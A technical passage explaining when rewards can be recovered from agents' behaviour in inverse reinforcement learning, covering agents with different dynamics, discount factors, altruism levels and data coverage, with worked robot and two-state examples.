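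The delivery robots illustrate both cases. We can't tell from their behaviour whether the same number has been added to both routes' rewards. A third robot with a medium motor also passes the junction once, so adding this number doesn't affect its choice, and any reward that fits the first two robots also works for the third.

Now consider a robot that has a 50% chance of getting up the ramp and, when it fails, rolls back to the junction, where it can try again. Under the true reward, and without the randomness bonus, repeatedly trying the ramp is worth 6.36 and the corridor is worth 6, so the robot should use the ramp. If we subtract 2 from the rewards of both routes, the new reward still fits the strong and weak robots perfectly. But for this robot, the 2 is subtracted every time it tries the ramp. Repeatedly trying the ramp is then worth 2.73 and the corridor 4, so the robot takes the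 wrong route.

More agents can narrow down the reward even when it can't be identified, as a windy gridworld in the experiments by Rolland and colleagues shows. Its 400 states combine 100 squares with four wind directions, and the wind pushes the agent one extra step. The wind's direction is random at each step and exogenous, so the reward can't be identified. Each additional expert who faced a different wind distribution narrowed the reward down further, up to the fourth. A fifth added nothing, and rewards that fitted the four experts gave optimal behaviour under new wind distributions. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed is linked to the number of wind directions.

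They found a similar result in a standard economic model in which a firm decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and its exogenous productivity, with 20 levels of each, and the firm chooses among 20 investment rates. The two observed environments differed only in the standard deviation of the productivity shocks, which was 0.02 in one and 0.04 in the other. The rank was 552, far below the required 799.

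That leaves 248 free numbers, including the constant. The exogenous variable alone accounts for only 20 of them. Others arise because capital evolves the same way in both environments, so any shaping term based on capital alone is common to both. The two environments nevertheless generalised to a third whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6. An economist with this model could forecast investment in a far more volatile economy from either of two rewards, even if they imply different things about what the firm values.

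### What assumptions about the reward can add

An observer can also reduce the ambiguity by assuming that the reward has a particular form. Many early papers assumed that it depends only on the state. If that is true, one agent can be enough. Two actions in the same state then have the same immediate reward, so any difference in how often the agent takes them must come from where they lead:

λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(b|s) = γ Σ (P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b)) V(s').

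In the two-state example, A's frequencies give 0.9 = 0.9 × (V(1) − V(0)), so the gap in value is 1, and the true reward follows without information from B.

Fu, Luo and Levine gave conditions for recovering state-only rewards in their 2018 paper on adversarial IRL. Cao and colleagues observe that these conditions are imprecise about the role of actions and, on some readings, insufficient. For example, if the agent has only one action, its behaviour carries no information about the reward, even though all transitions may be possible. The exact requirement is that only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action. The agent's choices then reveal all the differences in value between states.

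For deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues turn this into a condition one can check on a map. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. A chessboard on which every move changes the colour of the agent's square fails this test, because squares of different colours are never linked. Adding c to the reward on black squares and subtracting γc on white ones leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

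A related obstacle appears in *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024), which studies tasks with a deadline and rewards that can depend on the action. On a 5-by-5 grid with 15 steps, one agent's behaviour identified the reward up to a constant when the agent could stay in the same square, but not when that option was removed.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can produce a badly wrong reward when the assumption is false, as it is for the delivery robots, whose reward also depends on the route they take. With λ = 1, the strong robot's log-odds of 1.55 in favour of the ramp would have to come entirely from the 5% chance of stalling. This requires 0.9 × 0.05 × (V(stalled) − V(dock)) = 1.55, which makes a stall worth 34 more than a delivery. The resulting reward fits the strong robot perfectly, but a planner that used it would steer robots towards stalling.

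The observer can detect the mistake by watching the weak robot. Its log-odds are −2.5 and its chance of stalling is 50%, so the same calculation makes a stall worth 5.6 less than a delivery. No state-only reward fits both robots, so the observer has to give up the assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

A less drastic restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as a firm's sales or its stock of capital. The unknowns are then the d weights and the agents' values. Rolland and colleagues add the equations that connect the features with A's behaviour, and show that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the rank of the enlarged matrix is 2n + d − 1. If no combination of the features gives a constant and the rank is 2n + d, the observer recovers the reward exactly.

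In the investment model, the true reward is a weighted sum of sales, the value of the remaining capital and investment, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. Given these three features, the enlarged matrix had rank 803, which equals 2 × 400 + 3, and the method recovered the weights exactly. Without the features, the same two environments had left 248 free numbers.

Shehab and colleagues explain this geometrically. The rewards that fit the behaviour form one set, the rewards that the features can express form another, and only the rewards in both sets remain. If the features can't express the true reward, no reward may remain, which at least alerts the observer to the problem. But a single false reward may remain instead.

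### Agents with different patience

Agents with the same dynamics can still reveal more about the reward together than separately if they discount the future differently. They give the same weight to the immediate reward, but a more patient agent gives more weight to later rewards, so comparing the agents helps to separate the immediate reward from later ones.

Suppose the observer also sees agent A with γ = 0.5, again with λ = 1. Under the true reward, the agent now chooses "move" in state 0, which leads to state 1, about 62% of the time, compared with 71% at γ = 0.9. Under r′, which gives an immediate reward of 9 for that choice, it would choose "move" about 99% of the time. The two rewards are indistinguishable at γ = 0.9, but a few dozen choices at γ = 0.5 would be enough to tell them apart.

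Rolland and colleagues derive the general condition for agents with the same dynamics and different discount factors. If functions v_1 and v_2 produce the same shaping term for both agents, then

v_1(s) − v_2(s) = Σ P(s'|s,a) (γ_1 v_1(s') − γ_2 v_2(s'))

for every action a. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the function γ_1 v_1 − γ_2 v_2 must have the same expected next value under every action. If only constants have this property, then γ_1 v_1 − γ_2 v_2 is constant, the equation makes v_1 − v_2 constant as well, and so both functions are constant. This is the same requirement as for recovering a state-only reward from one agent. A second discount factor therefore does the work of the state-only assumption, without the risk that the assumption is false.

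Cao and colleagues tested this in a random environment with ten states and five actions. Their algorithm, given one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, found rewards that reproduced the agent's behaviour almost exactly but were wrong. When they added the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the algorithm came close to the true reward, up to a constant, from all six random starting points. They also prove that two discount factors are always enough in a classic family of control problems, where the state is a single number, actions change it linearly and the reward is quadratic.

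Two discount factors may also be enough to predict how an agent with a third would behave, even if they don't identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that this works if there is one action that leads to the same distribution of states whether it is taken before or after any other action. Without such an action the prediction can fail, as they show with an example that has three states and two actions. But the condition isn't necessary. The edges of the grid in the windy gridworld violate it slightly, and predictions from two discount factors still generalised to a third.

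These results assume that the observer knows how patient each agent is, which is rarely true when the agents are people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive care, where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others. The doctors may share a goal but weigh immediate changes in a patient's condition differently.

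Yao and colleagues show that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, there may be no reward that fits all the experts. Worse, the only reward that fits, up to a constant, may be false. The rank condition guarantees that at most one reward, up to a constant, fits under the assumed discount factors and dynamics, but it doesn't guarantee that these assumptions are correct.

One test used a small simulated task in which experts choose between a more certain reward and a larger one. With two experts, every pair of discount factors tried on a fine grid had a unique reward that fitted both experts perfectly, but about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. With three experts, a fitting reward existed only for the true discount factors, and the same was true in two other simulated tasks. Each additional expert adds nk equations but only n new values and one new discount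 factor, so a wrong assumption soon leads to a contradiction.

Discount factors are harder to recover from experts that always take their best action. In the same small task, the algorithm that Yao and colleagues designed for such experts correctly ranked the three experts by patience but did not recover their discount factors. The learned reward still transferred well to new tasks.

### Agents in different company

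When an agent interacts with others, their behaviour is part of its environment. A cook who reaches for the pot gets a different result beside someone who passes ingredients than beside someone who blocks the way. Moving an agent to another group therefore changes the transition dynamics it faces, even if the kitchen stays the same.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to determine whether someone who helps a colleague cares about the colleague or simply enjoys the task, which one group's behaviour leaves open. In their model each agent has its own intrinsic reward, so the agents don't strictly share a single reward. The agents are still connected because each maximises its own intrinsic reward plus an altruism level times the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group. An agent with an altruism level of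 0 is selfish, an agent with a level of 1 cares about the others' average reward as much as its own, and an agent with a negative level wants the others to do badly.

Their identification theorem uses the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues, but replaces the two physical environments with the dynamics an agent faces in two different groups. They consider N + 1 agents in groups of N and observe each agent in two groups, which can take as few as three groups in total. If the rank condition holds for every agent's pair of groups, the observer can identify all the altruism levels exactly and all the intrinsic rewards up to a constant.

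A wrong altruism level has to be offset by an error somewhere else. The agent's values can't offset it, because the rank condition lets them shift only by a constant. An error in the intrinsic rewards could offset it in one group, but the same error would have a different effect in a group with different colleagues.

The theorem assumes that the agents know one another's rewards, treat everyone with the same degree of altruism and are in an equilibrium where none would gain by changing its policy. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the rank condition is hard to verify in practice and that an observer usually can't choose the agents needed to satisfy it. They therefore estimate a probability distribution over rewards and altruism levels instead of solving the equations.

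In simulated three-player games with 512 states, their best method had an altruism error of 0.024 with demonstrations from several groups and 0.352 with the same number of demonstrations from one group. An error of 1 corresponds to random guessing. Having several groups mattered less for another of their methods, which assumes that the agents are in equilibrium. Its errors in these games were 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one.

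They also simulated a kitchen in which three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs, and used the inferred rewards to train an artificial partner with any chosen level of altruism. With demonstrations from all three pairs, the partner's effect on a chef's success was close to that of a partner trained on the true rewards, with an average error of 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the demonstrations came from one pair. A partner based on an existing method did not help its chef more as its intended altruism increased, and sometimes the chef did worse.

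## How different must the dynamics be when demonstrations are limited?

The rank condition either holds or fails, which is enough for an observer who knows both agents' policies exactly. With a finite set of demonstrations, an observer can only find rewards that fit the behaviour approximately. If the two agents' dynamics leave almost the same ambiguity in the reward, some of those rewards are badly wrong.

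### A wrong reward that fits both experts

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The first expert's next state is state 0 with probability 0.75, whatever action it takes. For the second expert this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β, for a small β > 0.

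Suppose the learner returns the true reward with its sign reversed, so that state 1 is worth −1. The first expert has no influence over where it goes, so it chooses at random under either reward, and the reversed reward fits its behavior perfectly. The second expert has a little influence. With β = 0.01, it takes the special action 49.8% of the time under the true reward and would take it 50.2% of the time under the reversed one. An observer would need roughly 100,000 visits to state 0 to tell these rates apart reliably, even though the rank condition holds for every β above zero.

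The mistake becomes costly under new dynamics, in which an agent in state 0 can either stay there or go to state 1, and can never leave state 1. At each step in state 0, an agent with the true reward goes to state 1 with probability 0.79. With the reversed reward, the probability is 0.04. Averaged over the two starting states, this agent loses about 4.81 of a possible 16.2 in discounted return, including the bonus for randomness. (The paper's printed formula for the new dynamics describes a slightly different case, in which the loss would be about 1.14. The published figure of 4.81 matches the dynamics described here.)

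The large gap between the two experts' transition probabilities, 75% against 25%, hardly helps the observer. If β were zero, the two experts would have the same shaping freedom, because raising the probability of state 0 by the same amount after every action in every state only adds a constant to each shaping term. So the size of the difference between two agents' transition probabilities is a poor guide to how much the second agent reveals.

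### Transfer with a margin of error

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour relax exact transfer by allowing a loss of up to ε. A learned reward r̂ is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under every dynamics in the set, the optimal policy for r̂ earns within ε of the best possible return under the true reward. Return here is measured per step, as 1 − γ times the discounted total, and includes the randomness bonus. The reversed reward loses 0.48 per step under the new dynamics above, so it is ε-transferable to them only if ε is at least 0.48.

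A learner can't measure ε directly because it doesn't know the true reward, but it can estimate how well r̂ explains the experts' behaviour. If each expert's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under r̂, the largest possible ε depends on the angle between the experts' shaping freedoms.

With n states and k actions, a reward is a point in a space of nk dimensions, and one agent's shaping terms form an n-dimensional subspace of it. Principal angles measure how far apart two such subspaces lie. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pair that gave θ₁, and so on up to θₙ. In symbols,

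cos θᵢ = max ⟨v, w⟩,

where v and w are unit vectors in the two subspaces and each is perpendicular to the earlier choices from its own subspace.

The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the subspaces share no other rewards, which is the rank condition. Its size measures how far the condition is from failing. In the example with β = 0.01, θ₂ is about 0.4 degrees.

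An observer who knows the dynamics can compute all the angles. For each agent, let P be the table of transition probabilities, with one row for each state and action, and let E be a table of the same shape with a 1 in the column for each row's current state and 0 elsewhere. The columns of E − γP span the agent's shaping subspace. The observer finds an orthonormal basis for each subspace, writes each basis as the columns of a matrix, and multiplies the transpose of one matrix by the other. The singular values of the product are the cosines of the principal angles. If the observer has only estimated the transition probabilities, the error in each angle's sine is at most γ/(1 − γ) × √(n/k) times the sum of the two agents' estimation errors in spectral norm.

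### Two nearly parallel lines

For agents A and B, whose "stay" and "move" have opposite effects, the geometry is two-dimensional. Apart from constants, each agent's shaping freedom is a line. The horizontal axis shows how much a change in the reward favours state 0 over state 1 when the agent chooses "stay", and the vertical axis shows the same for "move". With γ = 0.9, A's line passes through the origin and (0.1, 1.9), and B's passes through the origin and (1.9, 0.1), so the angle between them is about 84 degrees.

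We now replace B with A′, a copy of A whose next state is random 10% of the time, with both states equally likely. The line for A′ runs through (0.19, 1.81) and is only about 3 degrees from A's.

Demonstrations from A place the true reward inside a strip parallel to A's line. More demonstrations make the strip narrower, but A's behaviour doesn't show where along the strip the reward lies. The second agent's demonstrations give another strip, and the true reward lies in the diamond where the two overlap. The diamond is compact when the strips cross almost at right angles, but long and thin when they are nearly parallel, in which case a reward at its far end fits both agents as well as the true one does.

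If each strip extends a distance w on either side of its centre line, the farthest corner of the diamond is w/sin(θ/2) from the centre, where θ is the angle between the lines. This distance is about 1.5w for A and B, and 38w for A and A′.

The theorem depends on two more facts, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove for entropy-regularised experts. For a given agent, the "distance" between two rewards is the size of their difference after removing any part that is shaping for that agent.

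- If an expert is within ε̂ of optimal under r̂, the squared distance between r̂ and the true reward is at most 2ε̂/σ. This sets the width of the strip.
- An agent that uses r̂ loses at most the squared distance divided by 2η. The square appears because a slight departure from the best policy costs very little.

The numbers σ and η depend on the problem. Putting these together with the geometry, r̂ is ε-transferable to all possible dynamics with

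ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)).

The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is 2.2 for the pair A and B, and about 1,480 for A and A′. If the other constants are equal, the guarantee is about 660 times weaker for A and A′.

We can check this by solving for the reward directly. Let g be the difference in value between state 1 and state 0 for agent A. The true g is 1. Let L be the log-odds that an agent chooses the action intended to lead to state 1. The equations give g = (L_A + L_B)/1.8 for A and B, and g = (L_A − L_A′)/0.09 for A and A′. The second estimate depends on the small difference between log-odds of 0.90 and 0.81, which correspond to choosing that action 71.1% and 69.2% of the time. An error of 0.09 in one of the log-odds changes the estimate of g by 0.05 with A and B, but by 1 with A and A′.

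To estimate g to within 0.5 with 95% confidence, from choices spread evenly over the two states, the observer needs roughly 50 choices from each of A and B, or 18,000 from each of A and A′. If the observer records equal frequencies for A and A′, it infers g = 0. The inferred reward is then the myopic one, which misdirects B.

More data doesn't help if the observer's model of the agents is slightly wrong. If A′ is a little less random than the observer assumes, with λ = 0.9 instead of 1, its log-odds are 0.90, the same as A's, and the observer infers g = 0 however many choices it sees. The same mistake about B would change the estimate of g only from 1 to 1.06. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for imperfect experts by adding a term to ε̂ that more demonstrations don't reduce, and the factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) multiplies this term too.

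With more than two experts, the theorem still applies to the pair with the largest θ₂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that the resulting bound may be loose. Several agents can each rule out a different part of the ambiguity in the reward even though no two of them rule out all of it, and a bound based on the best pair doesn't account for this.

### Different teachers, similar recipients

A companion theorem covers a reward learned from one agent and used under other dynamics P. Its guarantee is

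ε_P = (2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max)},

where D is the largest distance between two rewards that the learner considers possible, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between P and the agent's own dynamics. More demonstrations reduce the first term in the braces. The second depends only on the dynamics and on how much the learner knew about the reward beforehand.

An earlier paper by the same researchers showed that one agent's behaviour can't guarantee exact transfer, even to dynamics very close to its own, unless the learner restricts the possible rewards. Transfer to nearby dynamics is possible if some error is allowed. The sine of θ_max is at most γ/(1 − γ) × √(n/k) times the spectral norm of the difference between the two tables of transition probabilities, so a small enough change in the dynamics causes only a limited error.

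If B uses the misleading reward r′, learned from A, it loses about 12.4 in discounted return. If A′ uses r′, it still heads for state 1, choosing it 85% of the time instead of 69%, and loses only about 0.64. So transferring r′ is fairly safe for A′ but dangerous for B, even though B is a good second source of demonstrations and A′ is a poor one.

Both facts arise because A's behaviour doesn't determine where the reward lies on A's shaping line. A second teacher is useful if moving the reward along that line would noticeably change the teacher's behaviour, because its demonstrations then show where on the line the reward lies. A recipient is safe if the same move would hardly change the recipient's behaviour.

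With more than two states, the two theorems use different angles. The smallest angle after θ₁ must be large for a pair of teachers, while the largest angle between a teacher and a recipient must be small. Two agents can fail both tests. If the delivery robots have no choices at the dock or after a stall, the principal angles between the strong robot and the weak one are 0, 0 and about 53 degrees. They fail as a pair of teachers because the second angle is zero, which reflects the freedom to add the same number to both routes' rewards. They fail the recipient test because the largest angle is 53 degrees, so a reward learned from the strong robot alone may misdirect the weak one.

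Villin and colleagues tested whether it helps to learn from agents with different dynamics. They generated sets of ten random dynamics with chosen principal angles between them, each with 20 states and five actions. When all ten were equivalent, learning from several gave no advantage over learning from one. When all pairs were about equally far apart, the reward learned from 100 demonstrations in a single dynamics had a worst loss of 0.18 on 1,000 new dynamics. Spreading the 100 demonstrations evenly over the ten reduced this to 0.03.

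### How many demonstrations are enough?

To find a reward that fits all the experts, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour minimise the sum of the experts' suboptimalities, meaning how far each expert's recorded behaviour falls short of the best behaviour under the candidate reward and that expert's own dynamics. The algorithm starts with any reward and repeats three steps:

1. For each expert's dynamics, compute a nearly optimal policy for the current reward and simulate it.
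2. Compare how often the simulated agent and the expert visit each state and action, and add up the differences over all the experts.
3. Raise the reward where the experts go more often than the simulated agents, lower it where they go less often, and bring the result back within the permitted range.

The learner outputs the average of the rewards from all rounds. It uses each expert's own dynamics in the first step, so it doesn't mistake a difference in circumstances for a difference in preferences. With K experts, K/ε̂² demonstrations from each and K²/ε̂² rounds are enough, up to constants and logarithmic factors, to make every expert ε̂-optimal with high probability.

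They tried the algorithm on a windy grid of 36 squares, and repeated the test with ten true rewards, each giving +1 or −1 to ten randomly chosen combinations of square and action. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and both winds had the same probability (0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1) of pushing the agent one extra square. Each expert supplied between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations of 100 steps. The learned rewards were then used in two new environments. One had a south wind that always pushed the agent an extra square, and the other had no wind but rotated controls, so that "right" moved the agent down.

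Stronger winds increased θ₂, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and improved transfer to both new environments, especially the one with rotated controls. More demonstrations also brought the learned reward closer to the true one. When θ₂ was small, the result depended heavily on the algorithm's random starting reward, as one would expect if many rewards along a thin diamond fit the data about equally well.

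This supports the theorem's main prediction, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the method needed a large number of demonstrations. They attribute this to overfitting, because the algorithm tries to match the recorded visits, including their random fluctuations. Describing the reward with a few features would reduce the overfitting.

The theorem's constants are far too large to tell anyone how many demonstrations to collect. With the usual entropy bonus, based on Shannon entropy, the full guarantee is

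ε = ε̂ × 2H² D n k^(2+H) exp(2RH/λ) / (ν² λ sin²(θ₂/2)).

Here H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. R is the largest absolute reward, and ν is the smallest share of discounted time that any policy can spend in any state. H appears in two exponents. Even though agents A and B are 84 degrees apart, ε is about 3 × 10¹⁸ times ε̂ for them when rewards are between −1 and 1, λ = 1 and both starting states are equally likely.

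Most of this comes from a cautious assumption about rare actions. Rare actions reveal little, so the proof needs a lower limit on each action's probability. Here that limit is about one in a trillion, but A takes its worse action 29% of the time. A bonus based on Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness, raises the limit to about one in 3,900 and removes the exponential dependence on the horizon, but the multiplier for A and B is still about 4 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their conditions as sufficient for the worst case and leave open whether they are necessary. The bound is therefore useful for comparing pairs of teachers, but not for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

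*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by the same two researchers, proves a bound on the loss that falls as 1/N with N demonstrations, so halving the loss takes twice as much data. Earlier guarantees for this kind of method fell as 1/√N, which meant four times as much. The sampling error in the expert's average behaviour is of order 1/√N, and it shifts the estimated reward by a similar amount. Because the loss is roughly quadratic near the best-fitting reward, this shift raises it by only order 1/N. The main technical step is to prove that the loss's curvature changes slowly enough for this argument to work with finite data.

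They also prove that, when the dynamics are deterministic and the features can express the true reward, no method for estimating the reward's weights can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The result doesn't require the expert to visit every state often. But it covers only one environment, tasks with a deadline, and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It also measures errors in the reward by their effect on that expert's behaviour, so an error along the expert's shaping line counts as zero, even if it would matter a lot to another agent.

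At the faster rate, similar teachers need fewer demonstrations, though still far more than different ones. For the same guarantee, the pair A and A′ needs an ε̂ about 660 times smaller than A and B do. This takes about 440,000 times as many demonstrations if ε̂ falls as 1/√N, but about 660 times as many if it falls as 1/N. The second figure is much closer to the ratio of 18,000 to 50 in the direct calculation. Villin and colleagues extend the 1/N rate to demonstrations from several dynamics, again for rewards with known features. For a recipient whose dynamics are not among these, their bound has a second term, which measures how strongly the recipient's behaviour depends on parts of the reward that none of the teachers reveals. More demonstrations from the same teachers don't reduce this term.

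## What happens when agents demonstrate in different situations?

The guarantees for limited data weaken when a state is hard to reach, and they fail when an agent never reaches it. Real demonstrations usually have such gaps. Whether the gaps matter depends on coverage, which is how fully the demonstrations include the states and actions where the reward will be used.

Agents may demonstrate in different situations for several reasons. Identical robots that start on different floors follow the same policy wherever both go, so a learner can pool their records as if one robot had made them. Robots with different bodies may not reach the same places. A wide robot that can't fit through the storeroom door never demonstrates inside, so a learner can't infer the storeroom's value from the robot's absence. Its policy near the door also differs from a narrow robot's, so pooling their records produces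 a blend that matches neither policy. Agents may differ in skill or randomness too. Tran and colleagues note that a more random agent visits more of the environment, but its choices show less clearly which actions it prefers.

### Places that no demonstrator visits

To calculate the reward r(s,a) from behaviour, the observer needs the agent's action frequencies in state s. If the agent never visits s, the reward of every action there is unknown. On the grid of 100 squares with four actions, a complete record fixes 300 of the 400 numbers in the reward. The record of a robot that visits only 60 squares fixes 180, however long the observer watches.

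*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies this problem for a learner with a fixed dataset. Even with infinitely many samples, the learner can't know the transition probabilities in parts of the environment that the data don't cover, so it can't determine the feasible set. The paper proposes estimating one set that certainly lies inside the feasible set and another that certainly contains it. It also relaxes the definition of a feasible reward. The usual definition requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, but the paper requires only that the policy earn the highest possible return from the expert's starting states. It then doesn't matter which actions are optimal under the reward in states the expert never reaches, because an agent that follows the expert won't reach them either. This reasoning holds for an agent with the expert's dynamics and starting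 states, but a narrow robot may well enter the storeroom that the wide robot never saw.

The learner fills such gaps with its default assumptions. Lazzati and colleagues mention a reward that fits any deterministic expert, which is 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for everything else. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, has a similar reward that gives the same positive value to every state and action that some demonstrator visited and zero to the rest. All the demonstrators are optimal under this reward, whatever they wanted. If a learner used it to guide the narrow robot, the robot would stay out of the storeroom even when the shortest route went through it.

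Setting unknown rewards to zero can bias a planner toward or away from unknown squares. If every step in the known squares has a reward of -1, unknown squares with a reward of 0 look better, and the planner sends the robot into them. Adding 2 to the known rewards fits the behaviour equally well, but now the unknown squares look worse. Adding a constant is harmless only if the learner adds it to every square, including those where it has no data.

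Tran and colleagues measured how such gaps affected performance in their simulated recommender system. For two methods that learned from each user separately, the return fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of time the learned policy spent in states missing from that user's record. Their own method showed no clear decline. It assumes that all users' policies combine a few common patterns, so one user's choices can fill gaps in another's record.

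For this to work, a state needs visits from users who differ enough to reveal all the common patterns there, as well as enough visits. In another test, Tran and colleagues deleted observations from the users whose choices revealed most about one of the patterns in certain states. The error in that pattern grew as they deleted more, and it grew more than when they deleted the same number without targeting those users.

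Their users have different rewards and the same dynamics, but agents with the same reward and different dynamics also need some overlap. The observer can write the equations behind the rank condition only for states that both agents visit. If two agents stay in separate parts of a building, there are no such equations, and each agent's shaping freedom remains. If two robots each visit 100 squares and have four actions, there are 200 unknown values, and the observer needs at least 199 independent equations. Each shared square gives one equation per action, so the robots must have at least 50 squares in common.

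### When the reward model is too simple

The distribution of demonstrations can also distort the learned reward in situations the agents do visit. Suppose each episode ends after one choice, each option has a single feature x, and the true reward is x². Agent A chooses among options with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Agent B chooses among options with x between −1 and 0. The learner assumes the reward is linear in x.

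The least-squares line is x − 1/6 for A and −x − 1/6 for B. The slopes have opposite signs, so the learner infers that A wants more x and B wants less, although their rewards are identical. The same happens when the learner works from choices. An entropy-regularised agent's log-odds of choosing x over y are (x² − y²)/λ = (x + y)(x − y)/λ. A straight line replaces the factor x + y with a constant, and x + y averages 1 for A and −1 for B.

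More data only make these slopes more precise. Each line is within 1/6 of the true reward where its own agent demonstrated, but at x = −1, A's line gives about −1.17 when the true reward is 1.

If the learner pools equal amounts of data from both agents, the best line is flat, so x appears not to matter. Averaging the two separately learned slopes also gives zero. If 90% of the data come from A, the slope is about 0.38. The learned reward therefore depends on how much data each agent supplied.

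*Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (2021) notes that the input distribution affects the best linear model even when the true function stays the same. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) finds the same effect in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. When the model can't express the true reward, the reward it learns depends on how many times each comparison appears in the data. Training can then reverse some preferences, or even lower the model's average reward.

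The usual correction is importance weighting, which weights each observation by how common its situation is in the target environment divided by how common it is in the data. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa, 2023) shows that this correction is needed to get the best approximation for the target when the model can't express the true function. The correction may be unnecessary when a flexible model can express that function.

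Suppose 90% of the dataset comes from A, and the learner wants a reward for options between −1 and 0. It should give A's observations a weight of 0 and B's a weight of 10. This produces the right slope for those options but uses only a tenth of the data. If the dataset contained only A's choices, no weighting could produce that slope. The weights also suit only those options, so an agent that faces other options needs a different line.

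If the learner adds x² as a second feature, it infers the same reward from both agents. Conflicting estimates from agents that are assumed to share a reward are therefore a useful warning that the model may be missing a feature, although they could also mean that the agents have different rewards.

### Agents with different and unknown randomness

An entropy-regularised agent's choices depend on its reward divided by λ, so doubling both the reward and λ leaves the policy unchanged in one-step and longer tasks. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this ambiguity for competing agents and notes that a wrong assumption about λ puts the learned rewards on the wrong scale. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) shows that a policy determines both reward and λ once the learner fixes a centre and a size for the reward. But the fixed size is a convention and doesn't reveal the reward's true size.

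For a single agent, the scale of the reward often doesn't matter. The trouble starts when a learner combines agents whose λ differs.

Suppose two robots share a reward with a penalty of 2 for a noisy corridor and 4 for a wet one. Robot A, with λ = 1, chooses between a noisy corridor and a quiet one. Its log-odds in favour of the quiet corridor are 2/1 = 2, so it chooses that corridor 88% of the time. Robot B, with λ = 4, chooses between a wet corridor and a dry one. Its log-odds in favour of the dry corridor are 4/4 = 1, so it chooses that corridor 73% of the time. A learner that assumes λ = 1 for both robots infers penalties of 2 for noise and 1 for water. If a third robot must choose between a noisy, dry corridor and a quiet, wet one, the learned reward favours the wet one, even though its true penalty is higher.

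The learner can correct this if it also sees B choose between noisy and quiet corridors. B's log-odds there are 0.5, a quarter of A's, so B's λ must be four times A's. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves a similar result for experts who compare pairs of behaviours with unknown reliability. Each expert's answers reveal only the product of its reliability and the difference in reward. If two experts judge the same pair, and the pair's rewards differ, the learner can put the two experts on the same scale. When chains of such comparisons connect all the experts, the reward is identifiable up to a constant and a common scale factor. If experts may systematically prefer the worse behaviour, this factor can be negative, because flipping the signs of the reward and of every expert's reliability fits the answers equally well.

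In tasks with several steps, the rank equations can serve the same purpose as these shared comparisons if there are enough of them. An unknown ratio between two agents' λ adds one unknown. The grid of 100 squares has at least 201 spare equations, which can be used to find the ratio. The two-state example has only one spare equation, and it holds for any λ the observer assumes for B. If the observer assumes that B's λ is 2 when it is actually 1, it infers that state 1 is worth 1.5 more to A than state 0, when the true difference is 1, and it can't detect the mistake from the data.

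A small error in λ matters less when the agents' dynamics differ substantially (A and B) than when they are nearly the same (A and A′). Villin and colleagues show that the loss of an expert with a different λ grows with the square of the mismatch. In their setting, a learned reward transfers about as well as the expert itself performs, apart from the usual sampling error.

### Coverage for the agent that will use the reward

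*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan et al., 2026) analyses a learner that has an expert's demonstrations from a source environment and transitions without rewards from a target environment with different dynamics. The target transitions need not come from an expert. The learner has to infer the reward from the source data and find a good policy for the target. To resolve the shaping ambiguity, the learner fixes the reward of an anchor action in advance, as economists do.

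Their guarantees depend on ratios that measure coverage. Most of these ratios divide the share of time some policy spends on a state-action pair by that pair's share of the data, and the guarantee depends on the largest ratio across all pairs. If the best target policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the demonstrations, the largest ratio is at least 10. If the demonstrations omit that pair, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

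| Quantity on top | Divided by | What a small ratio requires |
|---|---|---|
| Time the best target policy spends in each state and action | Share of the target data | The target data include what that policy would do and where it would go |
| Time the best target policy spends in each state and action | Share of the source demonstrations | The expert demonstrated in those situations too, since only the expert's choices reveal the reward |
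| Time spent in each state and action when following the anchor in the source | Share of the source demonstrations | The demonstrations show what happens after the anchor action, even when someone keeps taking it |
| Probability of the anchor action | Expert's probability of that action | The expert takes the anchor action reasonably often in every state |
| Share of the target data | Share of the source demonstrations | The expert demonstrated in all the situations recorded in the target |

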